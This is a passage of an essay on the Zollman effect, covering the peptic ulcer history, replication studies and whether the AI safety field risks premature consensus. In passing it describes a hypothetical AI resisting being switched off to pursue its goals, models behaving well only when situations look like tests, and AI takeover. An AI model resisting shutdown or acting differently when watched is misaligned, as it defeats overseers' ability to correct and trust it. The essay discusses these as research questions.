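A stubborn minority is also harder to interpret when one answer is better than the other. In the naming game, agents that refuse to go along with the majority just make everyone lose points until one side gives way. In a research field, the minority might be spreading an error, like Holman and Bruner's biased agent, or they might be the last people testing the better theory. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call it a critical open question whether their results carry over to groups exchanging claims that can be true or false.

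## Evidence from the history and record of science

Philosophers have searched the history of science for a real field that abandoned the better theory because its members communicated too well. They usually cite research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, but later historical work has cast doubt on this example.

### The ulcer story as Zollman tells it

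In 1875, two bacteriologists blamed ulcers on a bacterium that nobody had yet seen, and others soon blamed excess stomach acid. By 1900, at least four researchers had reported bacteria in the stomachs of people or animals, and some doctors later reported success treating ulcers with antibiotics. From 1915, doctors also relieved symptoms with antacids.

In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from 1,180 people. He found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings of bacteria in the stomach came from contamination, but he had used a stain that shows the bacterium in question poorly. In Zollman's account, most researchers then gave up on bacteria. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but no journal would publish his results and the authorities eventually fined him. In 1979,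 Robin Warren used a silver stain and saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* in a human stomach. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. After other researchers replicated their work, Warren and Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Zollman argues that researchers were pursuing both hypotheses until Palmer's study, which was convincing and widely read, made nearly all of them drop the better one. If fewer people had read or believed the study, the bacterial hypothesis might have been accepted sooner. Each researcher responded sensibly to what looked like strong evidence, so the mistake didn't require carelessness or bias.

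Even if this history is right, it matches Zollman's model only loosely. Palmer's error came from his method, not bad luck. A study of 10,000 people using the same stain would probably have missed the bacteria too, and looked even more convincing. Lykoudis also kept producing some evidence for the bacterial hypothesis after 1954, because he went on treating patients. His colleagues never saw this evidence or didn't believe it, whereas in the model a community that gives up on a hypothesis stops producing evidence about it.

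### Was Palmer's study to blame?

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. They say Palmer used hematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but is not good for finding these bacteria. Zollman says he used a Gram stain, which also shows them poorly. Zollman thought a silver stain would have been an odd choice at the time, because laboratories used silver mainly for nerve tissue. But in 1940 Freedberg and Barron had stressed its importance for finding stomach bacteria, and Palmer cited their paper, as Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann point out in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021). Šešelja and Straßer therefore suggest that information flowed too poorly in this community rather than too well, though they say this needs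 further study.

Radomski and colleagues asked whether there was still a bacterial research programme for Palmer to end. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language articles on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause (one of them in detail), while 145 contained the word "acid" or a variant of it. This comparison exaggerates the difference in support for the two explanations, because an article about the stomach may mention acid whatever its author thinks causes ulcers. But four articles in a decade is very few for a hypothesis that was supposedly still a serious rival.

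They also ran a broader search covering the decades before and after Palmer's study:

| Search term, combined with "peptic ulcer" | Articles, 1943–1953 | Articles, 1954–1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria and related words | 10 | 13 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 8 |
| Acid and related words | 71 | 136 |
| Vagotomy (an operation to reduce stomach acid) | 234 | 205 |
| No other term | 2,579 | 3,251 |

Articles that mentioned bacteria made up about 0.4% of the total in both decades, with no sign of a collapse after 1954. Most of the ten earlier articles were not about bacteria as a cause of ulcers. The search may have missed some relevant work, since it left out other languages and the database contains few articles from the early 1940s. But it would have to have missed a great deal to support the claim that Palmer's study played a central role.

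Several other developments had already turned researchers away from bacteria. Early in the century, Edward Rosenow blamed bacteria that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. His remedy, surgically removing every infected site, was dangerous and impractical. From 1943, surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Soldiers developed ulcers at an unprecedented rate in the Second World War, which drew attention to stress. By 1950, many researchers thought ulcers had several causes, so, unlike Zollman's simulated researchers, they were not choosing between two options.

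It is still unclear when the bacterial hypothesis lost its supporters. Radomski and colleagues say it may have declined gradually, collapsed at some point before the 1940s, or never had much support in the twentieth century. Zollman's mechanism might have operated in that earlier period, for instance when news spread that others had failed to replicate Rosenow's results, but showing this would require separate evidence.

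Frey and Šešelja had tested the causal claim in another way, by fitting their simulation of changing theories to the history. They assumed about 30 years of neglect in more than 90 years of research, so they looked for runs in which both theories had supporters at the start and the community agreed on the worse theory less than a third of the time. About 7% of runs on the cycle network fitted this pattern (21,705 of 309,932), compared with 0.6% on the complete network (1,802 of 310,010). Fully connected communities rarely kept both theories going for long enough, so Frey and Šešelja judged that wide sharing was an unlikely cause of the neglect. However, they assumed that both hypotheses had active supporters until the 1950s, which Šešelja and her later co-authors disputed. If the neglect began by 1943, it lasted about 40 years, and the comparison might come out differently.

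Zollman's 2010 paper contains a partial defence, since he conceded that his thoughts about what might have happened with ulcers were probably idle speculation and used the case mainly to introduce a general question. But at the end he returned to it and suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard of Palmer's result. In his 2025 survey, he argues for the value of diversity without using the ulcer case.

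Radomski and colleagues consider the traditional story implausible as well as false. They argue that if so many people had read Palmer's study, someone should have noticed the problem with the stain, and that a disputed result usually divides a field instead of ending the debate. Their first point is not decisive, because the warning about stains was already in print and seems to have made no difference. If hardly anyone was working on stomach bacteria by then, few readers had a reason to check.

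A better example may be hard to find. Radomski and colleagues say that a field would have to pursue the better theory and then drop it mainly because misleading results spread widely, not because of dogmatism or bias. The other famous cases of neglect, Mendel's genetics and continental drift, don't seem to fit. But historians can recognize a premature rejection only if someone later revives the theory, so the known cases may understate how often it happens.

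### Do independent teams produce more reliable findings?

Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared many research communities at once in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*. They took 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene, and compared them with data from the L1000 programme, in which robots measured the effects of drugs on genes under many conditions. A claim counted as replicated if the L1000 results pointed in the same direction. About 55.6% of the claims replicated, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.

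To study the communities behind the claims, Danchev and colleagues used 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and clear results in the robot experiments. For each pair of papers on a claim, they measured the overlap in authors as

authors in common / all authors of the two papers.

A claim's social independence is one minus the average author overlap between pairs of papers that support it. Suppose three papers support a claim, each with four authors, and the first two papers share two authors. Those two papers have six different authors in total, so their overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. The other pairs share no authors, so the average overlap is 0.11 and the claim's social independence is 0.89. Danchev and colleagues calculated the independence of methods and of cited references in the same way. They also measured centralization, which is high when a few people contribute to many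 of the papers on a claim while most authors contribute to only one.

| Feature of the research on a claim | Odds of replication at the highest value, relative to the lowest |
|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 |
| Social independence | 6.3 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 |
| Independence of references | 5.5 |
| Centralization | 0.36 |

By the last figure, if a claim from the least centralized community had a 75% chance of replicating, a claim from the most centralized one would have a 52% chance. Danchev and colleagues calculated these figures for each feature separately. When they considered all the features together, centralization and support in the literature largely accounted for the others. Among widely supported claims, those from decentralized communities were about 45% more likely to replicate. Widely supported claims from centralized communities were about as likely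 to replicate as claims that had appeared in a single paper.

One reason may be that teams that share members rarely contradict each other. Papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Another paper from the same group therefore adds less evidence than a reader might assume.

It is harder to show that decentralization makes findings more reliable. In a blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman suggested that other laboratories may prefer to repeat findings that hold up generally. Reliable claims would then attract independent teams, but recruiting more teams would not make a claim more reliable. Evans replied that outside laboratories can't know in advance which claims are right. He thought it more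 likely that the original groups keep agreeing with their earlier findings even when those are wrong. Danchev added that if unreliable claims stayed with their original groups, papers from those groups should often conflict, and they almost never do. But he accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

These replies don't rule out the possibility that outside laboratories try to repeat a false claim, fail, and never publish the failure. Only the original group's papers would then appear in the literature, and the claim's unreliability would have caused the centralization. Danchev and colleagues themselves think that researchers often don't publish results that contradict earlier work.

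Later work on published gene interactions supports the same conclusion. Claims were most likely to replicate when researchers concentrated on the same question but were socially and institutionally independent. This is only partly separate confirmation, because the work relies on the same L1000 data from robot experiments.

None of this tests the Zollman effect directly, because Danchev and colleagues measured shared authorship, not communication. Teams with no authors in common can still read all of one another's papers, as in a complete network. The data also cover only published claims, so they can't show how often a field drops a good idea. They are better evidence for having several separate teams than for keeping those teams from seeing each other's results.

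### What a simplified model can establish

Because there is so little direct evidence from real science, the case for the Zollman effect rests mainly on simulations. How much a simulation can show depends partly on its purpose. Some models only need to prove that something is possible, and one working example is enough for that, however unusual its settings. For example, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that words could not acquire meaning by convention unless people already had linguistic conventions. Brian Skyrms answered him with models in which meaningful signals emerge through simple learning and evolution.

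Rosenstock and colleagues think Zollman's models have a different purpose, "how-potentially" explanation. Such a model describes something that might happen in real communities and therefore deserves further study. They think further study is most clearly justified if the effect survives changes to the model, or if there is good reason to believe real communities meet the conditions for it. The Zollman effect appears only on hard problems, and they say nobody has a good sense of which real communities resemble which models.

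Frey and Šešelja are more sceptical about the value of showing that something could happen. They borrow an example from Paul Pfleiderer, who imagined a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and job loss, and so implies that people should drink all day. This follows from the assumptions but doesn't help anyone decide how much to drink. They argue that modellers who want to explain real events should vary a model's parameters, replace its unrealistic assumptions and calibrate it against actual cases. Until then, the model can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them.

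Testing many versions of a model helps only if they differ in the assumptions that matter. If every version assumes that researchers learn about a theory only when someone works on it, agreement among the versions can't show that real science works that way. But a shortage of historical examples doesn't refute the models. Radomski and colleagues point out that a real mechanism may go unnoticed because other factors are usually stronger, or because it operates only under rare conditions.

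Some advice that philosophers have drawn from the models goes beyond what the models represent. Rosenstock and colleagues quote Strevens, who suggested in 2010 that scientists might do better not to give too much weight to their colleagues' beliefs, if a few authoritative statements would otherwise stifle useful diversity. He cited Zollman's 2007 paper for its insight into how much attention to pay to authority. But Zollman's simulated scientists share only results, so his model does not directly support ignoring opinions.

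Zollman now writes that there is no simple answer to whether more connections help, and that many of the models' large-scale predictions remain untested. Advice to a particular field would therefore need evidence about whether its researchers drop theories after a few bad results, whether evidence about a dropped theory then stops arriving, and whether the field's questions are hard enough for chance to mislead a whole community. The strength of evidence needed also depends on the advice. Reserving a little money for a neglected theory is cheap and easy to reverse, so a plausible model may be reason enough to try it. Asking scientists to withhold results would slow everyone down and make errors like Palmer's harder to catch, so it would need much stronger support than the history of ulcer research or the gene data can provide.

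## Is the AI safety field especially exposed?

AI safety seems to meet several of the conditions for premature consensus. Written out as an argument, the worry is this:

1. The field is small.
2. Its members are closely linked, so most of them see the same results and hear the same arguments.
3. Its questions give weak feedback, so early evidence can easily mislead.
4. Its researchers mostly work on whatever looks most promising at the time.
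5. The field is therefore in danger of dropping a good approach before anyone has tested it properly.

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum cited the Zollman effect and recommended close-knit groups of researchers with limited contact between the groups. The same contributor thought the effective altruism movement was surprisingly healthy, partly because it already had such groups. An essay on the forum argued that people who all come to AI safety through the same few authors will tend to make the same mistakes.

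McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought many of its members did not think enough for themselves. These are minimum figures, because not every topic came up in every interview. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers and funders often live and work in the same few places, and it warns of a bubble in which people mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer gets most of its own money from one of the funders it describes.)

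A field is insular if it has few links to outsiders, which is different from having many links among its own members. Critics of insularity want more links, whereas the Zollman effect is a reason to have fewer. Of McLean's eight critics, two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, and two wanted more attention to other disciplines. None of these complaints was about researchers sharing too much, and Ajeya Cotra complained that some safety researchers had been too secretive.

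The premises also have to hold quite strongly. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the Zollman effect shrinks or disappears as the settings move away from those in this table.

| Premise | Counterpart in Zollman's 2007 model | Setting at which the cycle had a clear advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The field is small | Number of researchers | About ten |
| Members are closely linked | Density | 1.00, compared with 0.22 in the cycle |
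| Feedback is weak | Difference in success rates, and trials per round | 0.1 percentage points with 1,000 trials, or about 3 points with one trial |
| Researchers follow what looks best | Myopic choice | Nobody tests an option she thinks is worse |

### How many people choose a direction

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The estimate draws on each organization's website, LinkedIn and publications. It is probably too low. One reader noticed that the figures for earlier years had risen since the previous version, and suggested that the current ones might be 50% to 100% too low for the same reason.

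Even 600 researchers would be a large community by the standards of Zollman's model. But researchers in the model choose their own projects, while many real researchers work on what their employer or funder has chosen. An earlier section gave a limit on how often a complete network loses the better option. For *N* researchers with evenly spread starting credences, that limit averages about 1/(*N* − 1). The table applies it under different assumptions about who chooses the projects. The figure of 67 is the number of active technical organizations in the 2025 analysis, and the figure of ten is an illustration.

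| Who chooses the approach | Number | Average limit on the chance of losing the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Each technical researcher | 600 | 0.2% |
| Each technical organization | 67 | 1.5% |
| A few funders and research leaders | 10 | 11% |

The risk from small size therefore depends mainly on how concentrated these decisions are. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Senior researchers also choose many of the projects that newcomers train on. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects projects from four training programmes and treats each as its mentor's bet on what will matter.

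Some lines of research also have very few people. In the 2025 list, organizations classed under interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, have about 120 staff. Those classed under AI control, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems that can't be trusted, have 11, and those under agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, have eight. The classification is rough, since it puts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. Still, a group of eight could easily disappear if its members got discouraging results or lost a grant, and then nobody would be testing its approach.

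However, the field is growing. The same author had estimated 300 technical researchers in 2022, so the number doubled in three years. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn figures showing that job advertisements related to AI safety rose by 91% in a year. That category includes policy analysts and compliance staff, so the increase is weak evidence of growth in research.

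Growth helps most if the newcomers start with different opinions. A hundred new researchers who learn from the same mentors and choose from the same list of projects add a lot of labour but few independent choices. People from other parts of computer science probably bring more independence. Transformer describes safety as a very popular topic in university departments that used to dismiss it.

### Who works with whom, and who reads whom

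*What holds AI safety together?*, by a group of social science PhD students, maps who has written papers with whom. The students chose 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors were in one connected component, in which a chain of co-authors links any two people. The students took this to suggest "a generally densely connected community".

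But a network can be in one piece and still have very few links. A cycle of 100 researchers is a single component with a density of 2%. In the students' data, 1,815 authors make about 1.6 million possible pairs. Only 1,724 links, a density of about 0.1%, would be enough to join 95% of the authors into one component.

The real density must be higher, because everyone on a paper is linked to everyone else on it. If each of the 200 papers had 12 authors, they would create at most 13,200 links, or 0.8% of the possible pairs. Very long author lists could raise this considerably. A single paper with 200 authors would add 1.2 percentage points. The density is probably a few percent at most, so the network is far from complete.

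The students also found that authors affiliated with more than one institution made up fewer than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the quarter who most often lay on the shortest paths between others. A mistaken idea could spread quickly through people in such positions.

The choice of papers may have affected these results. The students started from landmark papers and checked their list against the field's recommended reading lists. Papers chosen this way probably come disproportionately from well-connected authors. Readers pointed out that adding papers from training programmes could more than double the list.

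In Zollman's model, two people are linked if they see each other's results, and researchers read many papers by people they have never worked with. By this measure, the public part of the field may be close to a complete network. Researchers post preprints that anyone can download, and many discuss their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field can see a new argument within days. Nobody has measured how much of this material each researcher reads.

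Other results never become public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be approved. Another former researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

This kind of secrecy doesn't protect a field the way a sparse network can. In a cycle network, researchers see different samples of honest results, and misleadingly good results are as likely to stay local as misleadingly bad ones. If companies mainly withhold unwelcome results, everyone outside sees evidence biased in the same direction, in which case more links would help.

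Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how much researchers in AI safety collaborate with those in AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased software. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 presented at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

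The 83.1% figure may exaggerate the divide. About half of these authors had papers that matched keywords from both fields, yet the published percentages are consistent only if every author is counted on just one side. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have excluded the mixed authors from this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. They also stress that the connection between the fields depends heavily on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

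These figures describe links between safety researchers and outsiders, and don't show how densely safety researchers are linked to each other. The separation also gives little protection against premature consensus, because two communities can check each other only if they test rival answers to the same question, and safety and ethics researchers often ask different questions. Isolation can also waste effort where safety research overlaps with outsiders' work. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside neural networks, keep rediscovering existing methods.

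Neither study compares AI safety with another field of similar size, though the students are considering such a comparison. For now, there is no evidence that AI safety is more densely linked than, say, a small branch of biology, and the claim that it is *especially* exposed depends on that evidence.

### Two kinds of weak feedback

In Zollman's model, feedback is weak because chance can hide a small difference between methods. A lot of current safety research doesn't have this problem, because researchers can run thousands of automated tests. Suppose one training method prevents a bad behaviour in 51% of tests and another prevents it in 50%. If the 50% rate is already known, the better method will look worse in about 26% of batches of 1,000 tests. With 10,000 tests per batch this falls to about 2%, and with 100,000 it almost never happens.

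It is harder to know whether the tests measure the right thing. A method might work on today's models and fail on more capable ones, or a model might behave well only in situations that look like tests. Running another 100,000 tests of the same kind would then make researchers more confident in the same wrong answer. Palmer's study of stomach bacteria went wrong in this way because he used the wrong stain, and cutting links between researchers would not have fixed that. Researchers who use different methods are more likely to find such an error, whether or not they read one another's papers.

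Some questions, such as whether a method still works after a large jump in ability, may yield only about one useful observation per generation of AI models. Suppose a new method succeeds with 70% of generations and the old one with 50%. The new method would need 15 generations to have a 95% chance of succeeding more often than it failed, which would take more than seven years even with a new generation every six months. Such questions resemble Zollman's model much more closely, because a couple of early failures could discourage everyone and further evidence would be slow to arrive.

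The premise that feedback is weak was probably truer of the field ten years ago. Some of McLean's interviewees complained that safety research lacked the feedback loops of ordinary science, and nine criticized its reliance on abstract arguments. Evan Hubinger replied that theory had been the best option when researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

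### Leaders, funders and fashions

Some evidence suggests that safety researchers follow whatever looks best, but most of it is people's impressions. Four of McLean's interviewees described a bandwagon. Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer to others without realizing it.

*Transformer* cites mechanistic interpretability as an example of a research fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of this work, so at least one large group was willing to reduce its work on a popular approach. An outsider can't tell whether DeepMind corrected a mistake or gave up too soon.

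*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes an earlier consensus. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act according to human values, became more practical in the late 2010s. According to the essay, the community came to accept almost any argument that building more capable systems, or working with the companies building them, would turn out for the best. Paul Christiano, one of the main thinkers behind this shift, had correctly predicted that AI would advance more gradually than some colleagues expected. People then treated his correct prediction as support for OpenAI's research and strategy, although whether those were sound was a different question.

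The essay puts much of the blame on fear of criticizing powerful people and on ties of money, power and belonging. Its author says that fear of alienating OpenAI once led them to downvote a forum post about the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies.

This is the account of one participant, who doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. If the account is accurate, the community behaved more like Weatherall and O'Connor's conformists than like Zollman's researchers. Many of its members could see evidence against the shared view but had social reasons not to discuss it, so seeing fewer of their colleagues' results would not have helped them.

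Deference is different because someone who adopts Christiano's conclusion out of trust learns his opinion but not his evidence, as in the marble game. If a hundred people do this, a newcomer may count a hundred supporters for a conclusion that rests on one person's judgement. People who find AI risk implausible also rarely enter the field, so agreement among its experts that the risk is serious is weaker evidence than it looks. This selection doesn't affect their disagreements about what to do.

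### Claims without success counts

Some of the field's central claims are about systems that don't exist yet. One is that a sufficiently capable AI would resist being switched off whatever its goals, because it couldn't achieve them once it was off. Experiments on current models are relevant, but no one can run a thousand trials of such an AI and count the successes.

Bayes' rule still applies, since a researcher can estimate how much more likely she would be to find such a good argument if the claim were true than if it were false. If she estimates three times, she triples her odds that the claim is true. If a colleague then finds the same argument convincing, her colleague's agreement is only a second opinion on that argument. In Zollman's model, more trials eventually correct an unlucky result, but rereading a flawed argument may never reveal the flaw, and more readers help only if one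 of them notices it.

Neglect reduces new evidence, and this part of the model carries over best. If nobody works on agent foundations, few people will look for replies to the standard objections. Some new arguments will still appear, because an objection to one approach is often an argument for another, and researchers may find such objections while defending their own work. In the argument-based models described earlier, honest researchers usually did as well or better when they communicated more. The Zollman effect is therefore a poor reason to share less on conceptual questions.

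A researcher can also be right about a conceptual claim, such as that advanced AI will be hard to control, and wrong about which technique to work on. Trying techniques will sometimes produce success counts, even if the conceptual claim never does. "AI safety" covers both kinds of question, so no single network would suit the whole field.

### Advice from the same AI models

Many safety researchers now write code with AI agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ask AI models for feedback on their ideas. If most of them rely on the same two or three models, their work could become more alike even if they never meet. Research that the models do badly will look slow and expensive, so fewer people will choose it. If the models tend to give the same interpretation of an ambiguous result, researchers in different laboratories may adopt it by default and believe they reached it independently.

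Advice that makes each reviewer more accurate can still make the group less accurate. Suppose nine reviewers judge a proposal independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority will be right 90% of the time. If they all follow the same AI model instead, and it is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, because all nine make the same mistakes.

In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations, described earlier, uniform AI advice also reduced diversity, but nobody has measured the effect in AI safety. AI might even increase diversity there. If an agent can do in an afternoon what used to take a month, a researcher has time to test an idea she thinks will probably fail. The effect depends on whether researchers use the time they save to explore or to do more of what is already popular.

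AI safety also has a problem that most fields lack, because its researchers often use the models they study. If a model is poor at detecting a certain kind of misbehaviour, researchers who use it to check their work might miss that misbehaviour too.

### Disagreement, convergence and the cost of waiting

McLean's interviews also provide some evidence against the argument. He met more opposition to standard views than he expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven broadly accepted the story in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential group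 with distinctive views, so the interviews may understate the disagreement.

These interviews are about three years old and mostly cover what people expect to happen. In Zollman's model, the diversity that matters is in what people test. Two researchers who disagree about the danger of takeover might both work on interpretability, and neither would then produce evidence about other approaches. A survey of opinions therefore can't show whether neglected approaches are getting enough work.

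Another reply is that agreement may be a good sign. Some alignment researchers say that people who started in very different places have ended up working on basically the same problem. Suppose three people each have a 70% chance of identifying the better of two equally plausible approaches. If they choose independently and all agree, they are about 93% likely to be right. If two of them followed the first, they are still only 70% likely to be right. To judge how much the researchers' agreement is worth, one would need to know what each of them thought before reading the others.

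The strongest practical objection to slowing agreement is that AI is advancing quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. In the simulations of 100 researchers described earlier, the complete network agreed about a hundred times as fast as the cycle. If each round of research took a month, the complete network would take less than two years to agree and the cycle would take about 165 years.

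A deadline can also cancel the cycle's advantage in a small group. On Zollman's hard problem, that advantage is about eight percentage points for ten researchers. In some cases, the answer is useful only if the group agrees on it before a deadline. The complete network is then the better choice if there is more than about an 8% chance that the deadline will fall after it has agreed but before the cycle has.

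However, people can act before a field agrees. A company can use the best safety measures available for its next model while other people continue to test alternatives. Although urgency is a good reason not to delay results, it is a poor reason for every researcher to work on the same thing. If a wrong choice could be irreversible, that is also a reason to have an alternative ready.

### What the field could change

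Better tests would do the most to correct weak feedback, and they don't require anyone to share less. Researchers can run more trials when chance is the problem. When the tests may be misleading, it would be more useful for separate teams to study the same question with different methods, preferably on models from different companies. Two groups could also agree in advance on an experiment whose result would favour one approach over the other. This is harder to arrange for claims about future systems, but it would at least show which disagreements depend on evidence researchers could collect now.

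Funders could reserve money for neglected approaches to offset the tendency to follow what looks best. A tenth of the $205 million from Coefficient Giving would be about $20 million. A tenth of the technical field would be about 60 people, more than seven times the current staff of the organizations listed under agent foundations. Funders might favour work that current AI models do badly, since researchers who depend on those models are likely to avoid it. Some of the reserved money would go to bad ideas. Spreading the decisions among several independent funders would also address the concern that so few people choose the field's direction.

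An organization that drops a line of research could publish its reasons and say what evidence would change its mind. This would take very little effort, and it would help others tell whether the approach failed or just ran out of money or went out of fashion. It would be particularly useful in very small research areas, where the work can end when a few people leave.

As the field grows, training programmes could bring in more varied views by choosing mentors who disagree with each other and admitting more people from other disciplines. They could also ask newcomers to write down how they think AI might go wrong before they read the standard authors. Most of these first attempts would be naive, but they would give the programme a record of what newcomers thought before they learned the field's accepted views.

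It would be a mistake to respond to close links by hiding results.
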